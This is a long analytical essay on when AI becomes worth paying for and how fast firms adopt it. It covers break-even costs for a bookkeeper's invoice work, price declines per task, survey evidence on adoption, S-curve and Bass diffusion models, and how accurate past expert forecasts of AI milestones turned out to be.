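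The trials measured time, so they don't show how many errors the programmers missed or what those errors cost. But the first trial is a good reason not to judge AI's usefulness by asking people whether it helps them, because the programmers were wrong about whether it sped them up or slowed them down. An employer could test this by timing work in some months with AI and some without it, chosen at random.

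### Turning falling prices into a date

If only the run cost changes, the employer can work out how long to wait:

years to wait = ln(run cost now / run cost at break-even) / ln(factor by which the price falls each year)

If checking costs 30 dollars, rejected work costs 56 dollars and no errors are missed, the break-even run cost is 160 − 30 − 56 = 74 dollars. The 8-dollar agent is already well below that. But suppose the only system that does the invoices this well uses many agents that check one another and costs 500 dollars a month. Its price would have to fall by a factor of 6.8 to break even.

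| Price of doing the task | Wait |
|---|---|
| Falls tenfold a year | 10 months |
| Falls fivefold a year | 14 months |
| Falls 40% a year | 45 months |
| Doesn't fall | No date |

If the bookkeeper also misses a 2,000-dollar error in 5% of months, the run cost at break-even is minus 26 dollars, so somebody would have to pay the employer to use the system. Falling prices alone will then never make AI useful for her invoices. She also needs fewer missed errors, less costly errors or quicker checking.

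If the 8-dollar agent's rate of missed errors halves every year, it will fall from 5% to 3.3% in about seven months. But this rate is very hard to measure. To be reasonably sure that it is below 3.3%, the employer would need about 90 months in a row (seven and a half years) in which an auditor finds nothing the bookkeeper missed. Several firms could pool their records, or the employer could plant errors in the AI's work and count how many the bookkeeper finds. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the second method would probably underestimate the rate.

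### Is the cost of a completed task falling?

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Epoch AI found that the price per token of models that reach a fixed score on a benchmark fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For models that match GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell 40-fold a year.

A lower price per token doesn't necessarily make a task cheaper, because newer models often use many more tokens to reason before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell about fivefold to tenfold a year for the models that offered the best performance for the money. It fell only about half as fast for all models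 together.

Price declines vary widely around the averages. On a science test, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The estimate for programming is shaky because it relies on 21 prices from 19 models.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most capable models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The two findings are compatible because a given level of performance gets cheaper, while each new leading model does more work on each problem. An employer whose task needs only the performance of last year's best model can expect a falling price, but one who always needs the newest model may pay more every year.

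The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of running AI models will be a lasting economic burden, because a developer can spread the cost of training a model over all its users but has to pay again each time somebody runs it. Epoch AI replied that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any particular level of capability falls so quickly. The reply seems right for a forecast about one task, such as reconciling invoices, because the capability the task requires doesn't rise each year as the best models improve.

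The strongest reason for doubt comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which matched 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores to build a price index for AI, like those statisticians build for computers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, with a margin of error from 10% to 59%. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that were more capable than older ones but cost about the same. The index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

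Zhu could not tell whether the price per completed task had risen or fallen, and withdrew an earlier result. This isn't evidence that the price stayed the same, because his data on how many tokens each model uses per task came from one set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to every earlier month. He notes that Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. His data include only 14 of the 87 models behind their estimate, too few to check it.

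The estimates of 40% a year and tenfold a year differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that nobody with a choice would buy for a given task. Gundlach and colleagues focused on the best offers, which is closer to what the employer needs, since she can pick the cheapest model that does her invoices properly. But even when Zhu looked only at the cheapest model of above-average capability, its price per token fell by 37% a year, still far slower than fivefold. The studies also cover different periods, and prices may have fallen faster in 2024.

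A task that some model can already do will probably get several times cheaper over the next year or two. The evidence for such price declines is considerably better for 2024 and 2025 than for 2026, so it makes sense to also estimate when the model will be worth paying for if prices fall slowly.

For many tasks the dispute hardly matters. Redwood Research estimates that leading models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have got longer. For the invoices, 3% would be $4.80. There are exceptions, and the cost per task on a single benchmark ranged from 4 cents to over $31.

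Redwood Research concludes that cost isn't an obstacle to automation separate from capability. That is fair for the run cost, but the bookkeeper's time is also a cost. If an AI succeeds half the time, redoing the failures costs 80 dollars a month. With a run cost of 4.80 dollars, the AI is worth using only if checking each month's work takes less than about 75 dollars of her time, or just under two hours.

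### An early estimate for computer vision

Svanberg and colleagues applied a similar test to an entire category of work in 2024. They looked at computer vision in US businesses and proceeded in four steps:

1. They went through O*NET by hand and found 414 tasks that a vision system might do, such as checking that trays contain the required items.
2. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker has to be.
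3. They estimated what it would cost to build a system that accurate and run it for five years.
4. They compared this with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task.

These tasks accounted for 1.6% of all pay in the businesses studied. At the costs of the time, replacing workers would have saved firms money on tasks that made up only 23% of that share, or 0.4% of all pay.

The example of a small bakery shows why the share was so low. Bakers spend about 6% of their work checking the quality of ingredients. With five bakers who each earn 48,000 dollars, a camera that did all the checking would save about 14,000 dollars a year. Engineering a custom vision system cost around 1.8 million dollars before anyone used it. Even with free data, free computing and a minimal team, the engineering cost 165,000 dollars.

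The result depended heavily on how many workers one system could serve. With the minimal version, the share worth automating rose from 23% to 49%. If a single system could do each task for the whole US economy, the share would have been 88%.

Svanberg and colleagues also simulated when the work would become worth automating. If systems became 50% cheaper every year, half of the work would be worth automating by 2026. If they became only 10% cheaper every year, less than half would be worth automating even by 2042. These are some of the few published forecasts that start from the usefulness threshold, but they cover a whole category of tasks and assume the rate at which costs fall. The simulation also treats the cost of a system as one number. In practice, the parts that get cheaper quickly soon make up very little of the total, which then falls only about as fast as the cost of the part that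 gets cheaper most slowly. For the bookkeeper's invoices, that part may well be her own time.

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that firms would pay engineers to adapt a model to each task. They considered that general models might make this unnecessary, but thought such models were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely, partly because so much of the data is private. Today a baker can photograph a tray and ask a general model about it, which removes most of the cost that made AI uneconomic for the bakery. A manufacturer that wants to recognise its own spare parts still faces the problem of private data. The 23% is best treated as an estimate for custom-built vision systems around 2023, rather than for language models in 2026.

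### Automating part of a task

Several of the same researchers have since dropped the assumption that a firm automates either the whole task or none of it, in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026). In their model, a firm chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for, and people do whatever the system can't. Accuracy gets disproportionately expensive near 100%, because each further improvement takes more data and computing than the last, so the cheapest choice is often a fairly good system with a person to handle the rest.

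The newer study surveyed 3,778 people with knowledge of the tasks and again covered computer vision. Work accounting for about 11% of the pay for these tasks was worth automating for individual firms, mostly through partial automation. Svanberg and colleagues' figure was 23%, but they counted all the pay for a task once a machine was cheaper, whereas the newer model can include only part of it. The drop therefore doesn't show that AI has become less useful.

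Partial automation could make the AI worth paying for sooner for the bookkeeper's employer. Suppose 160 of the 200 invoices are simple and take a minute each, while the other 40 take two minutes. The AI matches the simple ones and passes the rest to the bookkeeper, who spends 80 minutes on them at a cost of 53 dollars. Adding 8 dollars for the AI and 10 for spot checks brings the monthly total to 71 dollars. This works only if the AI can identify the difficult invoices. If it matches one to the wrong order without flagging it, a spot check is likely to miss the error.

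Li and colleagues argue that partial automation will often remain the cheapest option in the long run. This is plausible for a firm that pays for its own system, but less convincing when an AI company pays for the extra accuracy and sells the result to every firm with the same problem. An employer who rents a general model doesn't have to decide whether another percentage point of accuracy justifies the cost of training. Li and colleagues' own results support this objection, since systems that serve the whole economy take over most of each task they are used for.

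Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth depend partly on how much work is worth automating. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two forecasts that use the same formula, which multiplies the share of the economy exposed to AI, the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate, the average saving and labour's share of the value produced. Acemoglu put the profitable share at 23%, the same figure as Svanberg and colleagues, while Aghion and Bunel used 50%. Acemoglu forecasts a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, and Aghion and Bunel forecast 6.8%. Raising only the profitable share to 50% would increase Acemoglu's forecast to about 1.4%. Better data on individual tasks would help reduce the uncertainty about this share, but most of the tenfold difference between the forecasts comes from the other inputs.

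### What the condition leaves out

The break-even condition leaves out the cost of set-up. If connecting the AI to the firm's accounts and teaching the bookkeeper to use it costs 3,000 dollars, a firm that saves 66 dollars a month needs almost four years to recover the money. By then it will probably have replaced the software. An accounting practice that does the same work for ten similar clients with a single set-up would recover the money in five months. AI therefore becomes worth using for the practice well before it does for the small firm, even if both pay the same for each run. The employer can include set-up by dividing its cost by the number of months she expects to use the system and adding the result to the run cost.

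AI can also save a worker's time without saving her employer money. A bookkeeper on a fixed salary costs the same whether or not AI does her invoices, so her employer gains only if she uses the spare hours for something valuable. Even when a tool would save money, firms often take a long time to start using it.

Comparing AI with a person who does the same task in the same way may miss larger gains from reorganising the work. In this example, the bookkeeper goes through the invoices once a month because opening all the records every day would be a nuisance. An AI could check each invoice as it arrives, so the firm would catch a wrong charge before paying it. The loss per error might fall from $2,000 to $200, which would save the employer more than getting the model for free.

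Some tasks have no current labor cost to compare with AI's because nobody has ever paid for them. Suppose the firm could recover 150 dollars a month by comparing every delivery note with the warehouse records and claiming refunds for missing goods. A person would need ten hours, which would cost 400 dollars, so nobody does it. If AI can do it for 20 dollars with 30 dollars of checking, it becomes worth doing. AI is worth using for such a task if it costs less than the result is worth, whatever a person would cost. Svanberg and colleagues leave out such new tasks, and so will a forecaster who starts from a list of what people do at work.

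## How long does it take people to adopt a useful model?

Most firms probably won't switch to AI for reconciling invoices as soon as it becomes cheaper than a bookkeeper. Some owners won't have heard of the product, some won't trust it with their accounts, and some will plan to try it after the tax year ends. To forecast adoption, we need to know how long people take to start using a model that would already save them money. The best evidence comes from surveys of workers and firms.

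### Who uses AI for which tasks

The most detailed figures for US workers are in the paper that Bick and colleagues published with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in August 2026. Nobody would sit through questions about all of O*NET's roughly 2,000 detailed work activities, so they narrowed the list for each person:

1. Respondents typed in their job title, and software matched it to an occupation.
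2. They saw the ten most important tasks for that occupation and ticked the ones they do, 4.7 on average.
3. Those who use generative AI at work ticked the tasks it regularly helps them with.

Nearly 14,000 workers answered in four quarterly rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, which gives an adoption rate for each task.

Bick and colleagues describe AI adoption as widespread but shallow. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024. More than 40% of tasks had adoption rates above 20%, meaning that more than 20% of the people who do the task regularly use AI for it. Fewer than 3% of tasks had rates above 50%, and the highest was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

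These rates count anyone who gets regular help with a task, however small, so they don't show how much of the work AI does. They also leave out AI that people use without noticing, such as automatic writing suggestions, so Bick and colleagues treat them as a lower bound. Some figures come from as few as 20 people, for a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. That may explain oddities such as the 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers who reported using AI at work.

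### What chat logs can and can't show

AI companies also have data from people's conversations with their models. Researchers have sorted samples of chats with ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot into O*NET tasks. Bick and colleagues compared these samples with their survey and found little agreement. Across 332 types of task, the correlation between the survey and the logs was 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.10 for Copilot. Correlations between the three sets of logs were also low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38.

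They attribute much of this to how the chats are labeled. If the bookkeeper asks ChatGPT to tidy up an email about a disputed delivery, a classifier without access to her occupation will probably label it as editing. Editing written materials makes up 15% of ChatGPT use in the logs, although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation for which O*NET lists that task. The survey would count her email under whichever part of her job it served.

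Even with perfect labels, a task's share of chats isn't its adoption rate. The number of chats about a task equals

people who do the task × share who use AI for it × chats per user

Suppose 100 of 1,000 bookkeepers use AI for invoices and each have one chat a month, while 90 of 100 translators use it for translation and each have 20. The chat logs would contain 18 times as many chats about translation as about invoices, though the two groups have nearly the same number of users. People who don't use AI leave no chats, so nobody could tell from the logs alone that 90% of the bookkeepers don't use it.

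Labels can't be the whole explanation, though. When Bick and colleagues merged the tasks into nine broad categories, the ChatGPT and Claude logs agreed closely, at 0.94, and both moved closer to the survey. The Copilot figures still didn't match any of the other sources well. The platforms may have different users.

Logs are better than surveys for some purposes because they cover every task people bring to a model, including those outside an occupation's top ten, and record what people did rather than what they remember doing. A forecaster could use logs to spot a new use early, then use a survey to measure what share of people have adopted it.

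### What firms tell the Census Bureau

The longest-running official series on firms' AI use comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports a share of 24.2% in the latest results, for 19 October to 1 November 2026.

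That was slightly below the 24.6% of the previous round, but the question had changed. After an order from President Trump, the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. The share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The fall in the overall share is therefore poor evidence that any firm stopped using AI.

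An earlier change to the survey question mattered more. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and since then it has asked about use in any business function. Willison (2026) charts both versions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. About 12% of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes in September 2025, and about 30% did by February 2026 under the broader wording. By October, 40.7% of these firms answered yes, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four employees.

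Measured adoption also depends on whether you count firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI around the turn of 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms were using AI. A forecasting question about adoption has to name the survey and its exact wording, because the choice can change the answer by a factor of three or more.

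The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* describes a paper by Highfill and Samuels that compares these predictions with actual use. On average, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use. Firms adopted AI more slowly than they expected at first, then briefly faster, and their recent predictions have been close. Total use often changes by only 2 or 3 points in six months, so an error of 2 points can be nearly as large as the change itself.

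### Does exposure predict adoption?

Researchers began rating tasks for exposure before any of these surveys existed, so the surveys are a fair test of the ratings. Bick and colleagues found that ζ, the score from Eloundou and colleagues that includes tasks that need added software, explains 44% of the variation in adoption between tasks, while the narrower α explains only 7%.

The scores are much worse at predicting who will use AI. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether a person uses AI for it, and ζ explains 3%. The task and the person together explain 44%, because some people use AI for most of what they do and others for nothing. Age, education, sex and race explain very little of the difference between people.

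Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, tried to improve on a single exposure score by rating the same work at four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and agents. They split O*NET's tasks into 99,157 smaller pieces and had three language models rate how much time AI could save on each piece, whether AI could finish it without a person, and whether people keep an advantage, for example because the work needs physical presence or legal authority. Average exposure rose from 12 points out of 100 for machine learning before generative AI to 27 for chatbots, 36 for reasoning models and 45 for agents.

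They then compared the scores with the adoption rates from Bick and colleagues' survey for 141 occupations.

| Measure of exposure | Correlation with adoption |
|---|---|
| Level before generative AI | −0.01 |
| Level with chatbots | 0.40 |
| Level with agents | 0.57 |
| Rise from before generative AI to agents | 0.71 |
| Rise from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |
| ζ, from Eloundou and colleagues | 0.73 |

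The rise in exposure predicts adoption better than the level does. Exposure to the older kind of machine learning is unrelated to who uses generative AI today, so subtracting it leaves a cleaner measure of what the new models added. But ζ, which dates from 2023, does about as well without any stages. With 141 occupations, the differences between 0.71, 0.73 and 0.77 could easily be due to chance. The models that did the rating may also have learned from their training data where people already use AI, which would make the newer scores look more predictive than they are.

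The staged scores are most useful to forecasters for choosing and ranking questions. Researchers can rate a new generation of models as soon as it comes out, see which occupations gain most, and expect more adoption there than elsewhere. These predictions will sometimes be badly wrong. Exposure rose by almost the same amount for software developers (57 points) and web developers (56 points), but 79% of software developers use AI at work, compared with 43% of web developers.

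The correlations also don't measure how fast people adopt a model, because they compare occupations with one another over a single period. If adoption doubled or halved in every occupation next year, the correlations would stay the same. To calculate a rate, researchers have to measure the same occupations repeatedly.

Dominski and colleagues give a rough idea of the delay for the economy as a whole. For each stage, they date the release of the first widely available system and when people began to use such systems widely at work. The gap was four months for chatbots, four for reasoning models and eight for agents. These dates are judgement calls, and the second date in each pair marks only the start of wide use, long before most people had adopted the systems.

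### The adoption curve

Adoption of a new technology tends to follow an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up as more people hear about the product, and levels off when nearly everyone who wants it has it. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

share using AI = ceiling / (1 + e^(−r × (t − midpoint)))

The ceiling is the share at which adoption levels off, the midpoint is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r is the growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes ln(9) / 0.8, or about 2.7 years, and going from 50% to 90% takes just as long.

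Around the turn of 2026, 7.9% of workers used AI to check materials or documents for accuracy or compliance, the closest task to reconciling invoices among those Bick and colleagues single out. With a ceiling of 80% and a growth rate of 0.8, use would reach 28% by the end of 2027, 40% in autumn 2028 and 50% in spring 2029. If firms' use of AI for invoices followed the same path, a forecaster would be right to doubt that half of firms will use it for them by the end of 2027.

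With a ceiling of 100%, two sets of figures imply rates below 0.8 a year. Willison charts a rise among large US firms from about 30% to about 41% in eight months, which corresponds to roughly 0.7 a year. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports a projection by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that the share of firms using AI will rise from 20% in 2025 to about 45% in 2030, which corresponds to 0.23 a year. Going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling would take about 3 years at the faster rate and more than 9 at the slower one.

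### Why early data don't fix the ceiling

The growth rate also depends on the ceiling a forecaster assumes. The table shows the curve fitted with four different ceilings to the rise in work use from 33% to 45% of US workers between August 2024 and May 2026.

| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate that fits | Workers using AI in May 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 a year | 50% |
| 60% | 0.51 a year | 58% |
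| 80% | 0.35 a year | 67% |
| 100% | 0.29 a year | 72% |

All four curves pass through both points. The survey rounds between those points would help narrow the range, since growth should already have slowed a good deal if the ceiling is 50%.

When few people use AI for a task yet, even extra survey rounds help little in forecasting how many eventually will. Suppose three yearly surveys find that 2%, then about 4.4%, then 9% of bookkeepers use AI for invoices. If we fit adoption curves to the first and last surveys, a curve with a ceiling of 80% gives 4.3% for the middle year, and one with a ceiling of 30% gives 4.5%. A survey of 1,000 bookkeepers has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish the curves. Yet three years after the last survey, the first curve reaches 47% and the second 26%.

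A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling on adoption separately. They could start with the share of firms for which AI would meet the break-even condition, then subtract the share that would refuse it at any price. That ceiling will rise as models improve and prices fall, so a curve fitted to this year's models can level off while actual adoption keeps growing.

### Independent adopters and imitators

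In the logistic curve, nobody can adopt until somebody already has. Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, removed this problem in 1969 by separating people who adopt independently, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, from those who copy others. In his model, the yearly rate at which the remaining people adopt is

p + q × (share who have already adopted)

Here p is the strength of independent adoption and q the strength of imitation. Among 1,000 firms with p at 0.03 and q at 0.4, about 30 a year adopt at first, all independently. Once 200 firms have adopted, the other 800 adopt at 800 × (0.03 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88 a year, 24 independently and 64 by imitation. Half of the firms have adopted after 6.3 years. Doubling p alone shortens that to 4.7 years, and doubling q alone shortens it to 4.0. With p at zero, the model reduces to the logistic curve.

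Separating p from q matters because different events change each one. If the maker of a popular accounting program adds invoice matching to its next update, p jumps, and the slow start may disappear. If owners want to hear from another owner before they let AI near their accounts, q matters more, and early figures will understate how quickly adoption will grow. Early data give estimates of p and q that are about as poor as those of the ceiling, so it is better to estimate p and q from similar products.

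Using AI for some tasks also seems to make people more likely to use it for others. Bick and colleagues found that workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Workers were also more likely to use AI for a given task when their other tasks were ones for which AI use is common. Bick and colleagues estimate that a 10-point rise in use for the other tasks adds 5 to 7 points to use for the given task. This assumes that keen users don't move towards tasks better suited to AI within their broad occupation, which may not be true. If the estimate is roughly right, a bookkeeper who already uses AI for emails will try it on invoices sooner than one who has never used it, so a forecaster should look at adoption across the whole job.

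### Why people wait

According to Bick and colleagues, a worker uses AI for a task if the gain exceeds the personal cost of starting. Part of that cost is the same for everyone doing the task, and part depends on the worker. To find where the cost might be high, they used ζ to predict the adoption rate for each task and occupation and looked for large gaps between predicted and actual adoption.

| Work | Use AI | Predicted from exposure |
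|---|---|---|
| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Prescribing medical treatments or devices | 4.9% | 25.5% |
| Estimating project or operating costs | 10.7% | 27.8% |
| Medical secretaries, for any part of the job | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Researching laws and precedents | 50.1% | 27.8% |
| Special education teachers, for any part of the job | 70.9% | 38.6% |

Prescribing is the clearest example of how liability can slow adoption. A clinician who passes on a model's mistake can harm a patient and will be held responsible, while the model saves little time on each prescription. Bookkeepers who check invoices face a milder version of the same problem.

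Regulation probably slows adoption among medical secretaries, because they handle patient records that US privacy law protects. A clinic may have to wait for a product that meets the legal requirements, and Bick and colleagues suggest that such products could raise adoption. Such delays can end abruptly, since one approved product can serve many clinics.

A lack of data probably makes it harder for models to estimate costs. To estimate what a project will cost, a model needs the firm's past budgets and supplier prices, which may be stored in systems it can't access.

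Integrating AI into a business takes longer than buying a subscription. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had been through the bank's training programme. Of these, 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The owners are far from typical, as the Census figure for very small firms shows, but even most of them still use AI only for selected jobs.

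The remaining cause is habit, and the best evidence for it is that people who do the same task differ widely in their use of AI. When one worker uses AI for a task and a colleague with the same job doesn't, the law and the model's ability probably don't explain the difference, but experience, confidence or a manager's attitude could.

All of these explanations are plausible, but none is proven, because the survey measured the gaps and not people's reasons for holding back. The exposure score could also be wrong, and AI may not yet be good enough at checking documents to be worth using. In that case, people who don't use it aren't adopting it late. To measure delay, researchers would need to know when AI became useful for a task as well as the adoption rate in the following years, and Bick and colleagues have only the adoption rates.

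### How fast it can go

Programming is the strongest evidence that delays can be short. About three years after the release of ChatGPT, 81% of computer programmers and 79% of software developers used generative AI at work. Even if 5% of programmers were already using it when ChatGPT came out, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% would need a growth rate of about 1.4 a year to reach 81%. At that rate, adoption would take 19 months to rise from 10% to 50%.

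Programmers face few of the usual obstacles. Their work is already on a computer, they can often test a model's output before anyone relies on it, and many choose their own tools. Bick and colleagues also cite autonomy as a likely reason special education teachers and chief executives use AI more than their exposure scores predict.

However, the 81% figure includes programmers who use AI for any part of their job. The rates for single tasks are lower, at 60% for designing integrated computer systems and 55% for designing websites. A forecaster who applies a whole occupation's growth rate to one task will probably expect adoption too soon.

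Invoices resemble code in that they are digital and a wrong total is easy to detect. But a bookkeeper at a small firm may have little say over the software, and the owner who does may look at it only once a year. The firm would probably adopt AI fastest through an update to its existing accounting program, because nobody would have to decide to adopt it. The bookkeeper might not realise that she is using AI, and so might tell a survey that she doesn't.

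## How accurate have earlier forecasts about AI tasks been?

An adoption curve can predict that half of firms will use AI for invoices by spring 2029, but the bookkeeper can't tell from the curve how reliable that date is. The accuracy of earlier forecasts gives some indication. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, and in 2025 they underestimated how much money it would earn. Very few of the forecasts whose outcomes are known concern the use of AI for ordinary work, and of those, some were too high and others too low.

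### What researchers expected in 2016

The closest precedent is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The first, in 2016, was the survey of 32 narrow tasks that Grace reported on. It had 352 respondents, and the group has since repeated it three times. The group's *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) gives the wording of the tasks. For phone banking, AI has to serve customers as well as human operators do without annoying them more, and handle one-off requests such as a replacement card. For translation, it has to do about as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, for most types of text and most popular languages.

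Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the researchers' median dates with what had happened by June 2023.

| Task | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | First done, by Alexander's grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone banking | 2022 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Translation | 2023 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| A history essay that gets high grades at school | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
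| Good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Poker good enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Folding laundry | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2066 | 2037 | Not by June 2023 |

By Alexander's count, the 2016 researchers predicted six tasks too early and six too late, so they weren't biased in either direction. Only one task fell outside their 90% ranges. This was Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers with a catapult, which AI still hadn't mastered by the end of its range. Alexander judged the 2016 survey about right overall.

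That verdict depends on when he made it. In 2023 he could check only the tasks that AI had already done or that the researchers had expected it to do by then, so he couldn't yet check the 2066 forecast for theorems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous unsolved problems in mathematics, in September 2026. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm the proof. But OpenAI also claims to have solved hundreds of other open problems, and if a fair share of those results hold up, the 2016 forecast was about 40 years too late.

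### What counts as feasible?

AI Impacts asked when each task would be "feasible". In 2023, this meant that one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do the task in under a year if it chose to, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on LessWrong. Researchers surveyed earlier probably answered much the same question, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all the questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

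The definition suits AI researchers, who know more about what labs could build than about what labs will want to build. But it is almost impossible to check when a task met the definition. If a lab could have built a phone-banking system in 2022 but worked on something else, there is no record that it could have. Alexander looked for the first time AI did each task, which usually comes later. Perhaps AI hadn't beaten the best Angry Birds players by 2023 only because no leading lab had tried very hard.

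Some grades were also generous. One task was to explain a machine's moves in any computer game in a way a layman finds concise and complete. Alexander counts this as achieved in 2022, but an explanation can feel complete and still be made up. His tables are inconsistent on two tasks. The table for the 2016 survey lists AI as transcribing accented speech as well as people in 2022 and turning a video into a 3D scene in 2021, but the table for the 2022 survey lists neither as done. He describes the laundry task as folding laundry as well as the best humans, but AI Impacts had asked about folding it as well as the median clothing shop employee.

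Better wording would have solved only part of this. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast AI milestones that failed because the public evidence couldn't support a forecast without strong assumptions. It points out that a criterion can be well defined even when the evidence for it is too poor to forecast from. For example, most people would understand what AI Impacts meant about phone banking, but settling the question would require comparing how much AI and human operators annoy customers at a range of banks, and banks have little reason to publish that.

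### Dates for things AI had already done

In 2022 AI Impacts asked a mostly new group of about 740 researchers about the same tasks, with the same wording. By June 2023, AI had done nine of them, all earlier than the new median forecasts. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

AI had already done three of the nine tasks before the survey. In 2019 an AI called Pluribus beat poker professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win that tournament in 2027. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs and group images of unfamiliar objects in 2025, but Alexander dates both to 2021.

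Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task AI could already do. ChatGPT is a fairer test because it came out three months after the survey ended. Alexander's judges ruled that it could do five more of the tasks, which the researchers had predicted were about four to ten years away.

The researchers were little better at predicting the order in which AI would become able to do the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the order they expected and the actual order at 0.1 to 0.2. With a correlation this low, the bookkeeper couldn't rely on such forecasts to judge whether AI will handle invoices before payroll. She could have done so if the order had been right, even if every date had been five years too late.

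Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a delay that sounds right for a task of that difficulty, whatever the year. Respondents put phone banking six years away in 2016 and five years away in 2022. Over those six years, the forecast date for the median task moved three years later. If people answer this way, some forecasts will come true by coincidence. The researchers surveyed in 2016 also gave AI a 50% chance of grouping unfamiliar images by 2020, but when asked about 2026, they again said 50%. Most of them had probably never thought about these tasks before the survey.

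In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. For most of the 32 tasks repeated from the 2022 survey, the forecast dates were earlier than they had been in 2022.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. A Hungarian article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that the analysis used answers from 1,580 researchers, about one for every 13 invitations. They expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. But they gave 2098 when asked when AI could automate every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the two answers are 56 years apart. A forecaster who asks people about bookkeeping is likely to get very different dates for the tasks and for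 the job.

One task forecast from that survey already looks much too late. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced its solution to an unsolved problem 21 months after the survey. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresented researchers at frontier labs, who publish less than they used to.

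### Do tournaments do better?

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned the AI Progress tournament from Metaculus, with prize money for accurate forecasts, an incentive that survey respondents don't have. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value. When Prieto combined all the questions, these errors cancelled out and the forecasters appeared unbiased. The combined result therefore hid the need to raise benchmark forecasts and lower most others.

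He measured accuracy with a log score, which is higher when a forecaster gives more probability to values near the true one. A forecast scores zero if it does no better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Metaculus's combined forecasts on these questions averaged 0.70, and about 30% of them scored below zero. The average for all questions on the site with numerical answers was 2.17. Questions with more forecasters didn't have more accurate forecasts, probably because every question already had at least 25.

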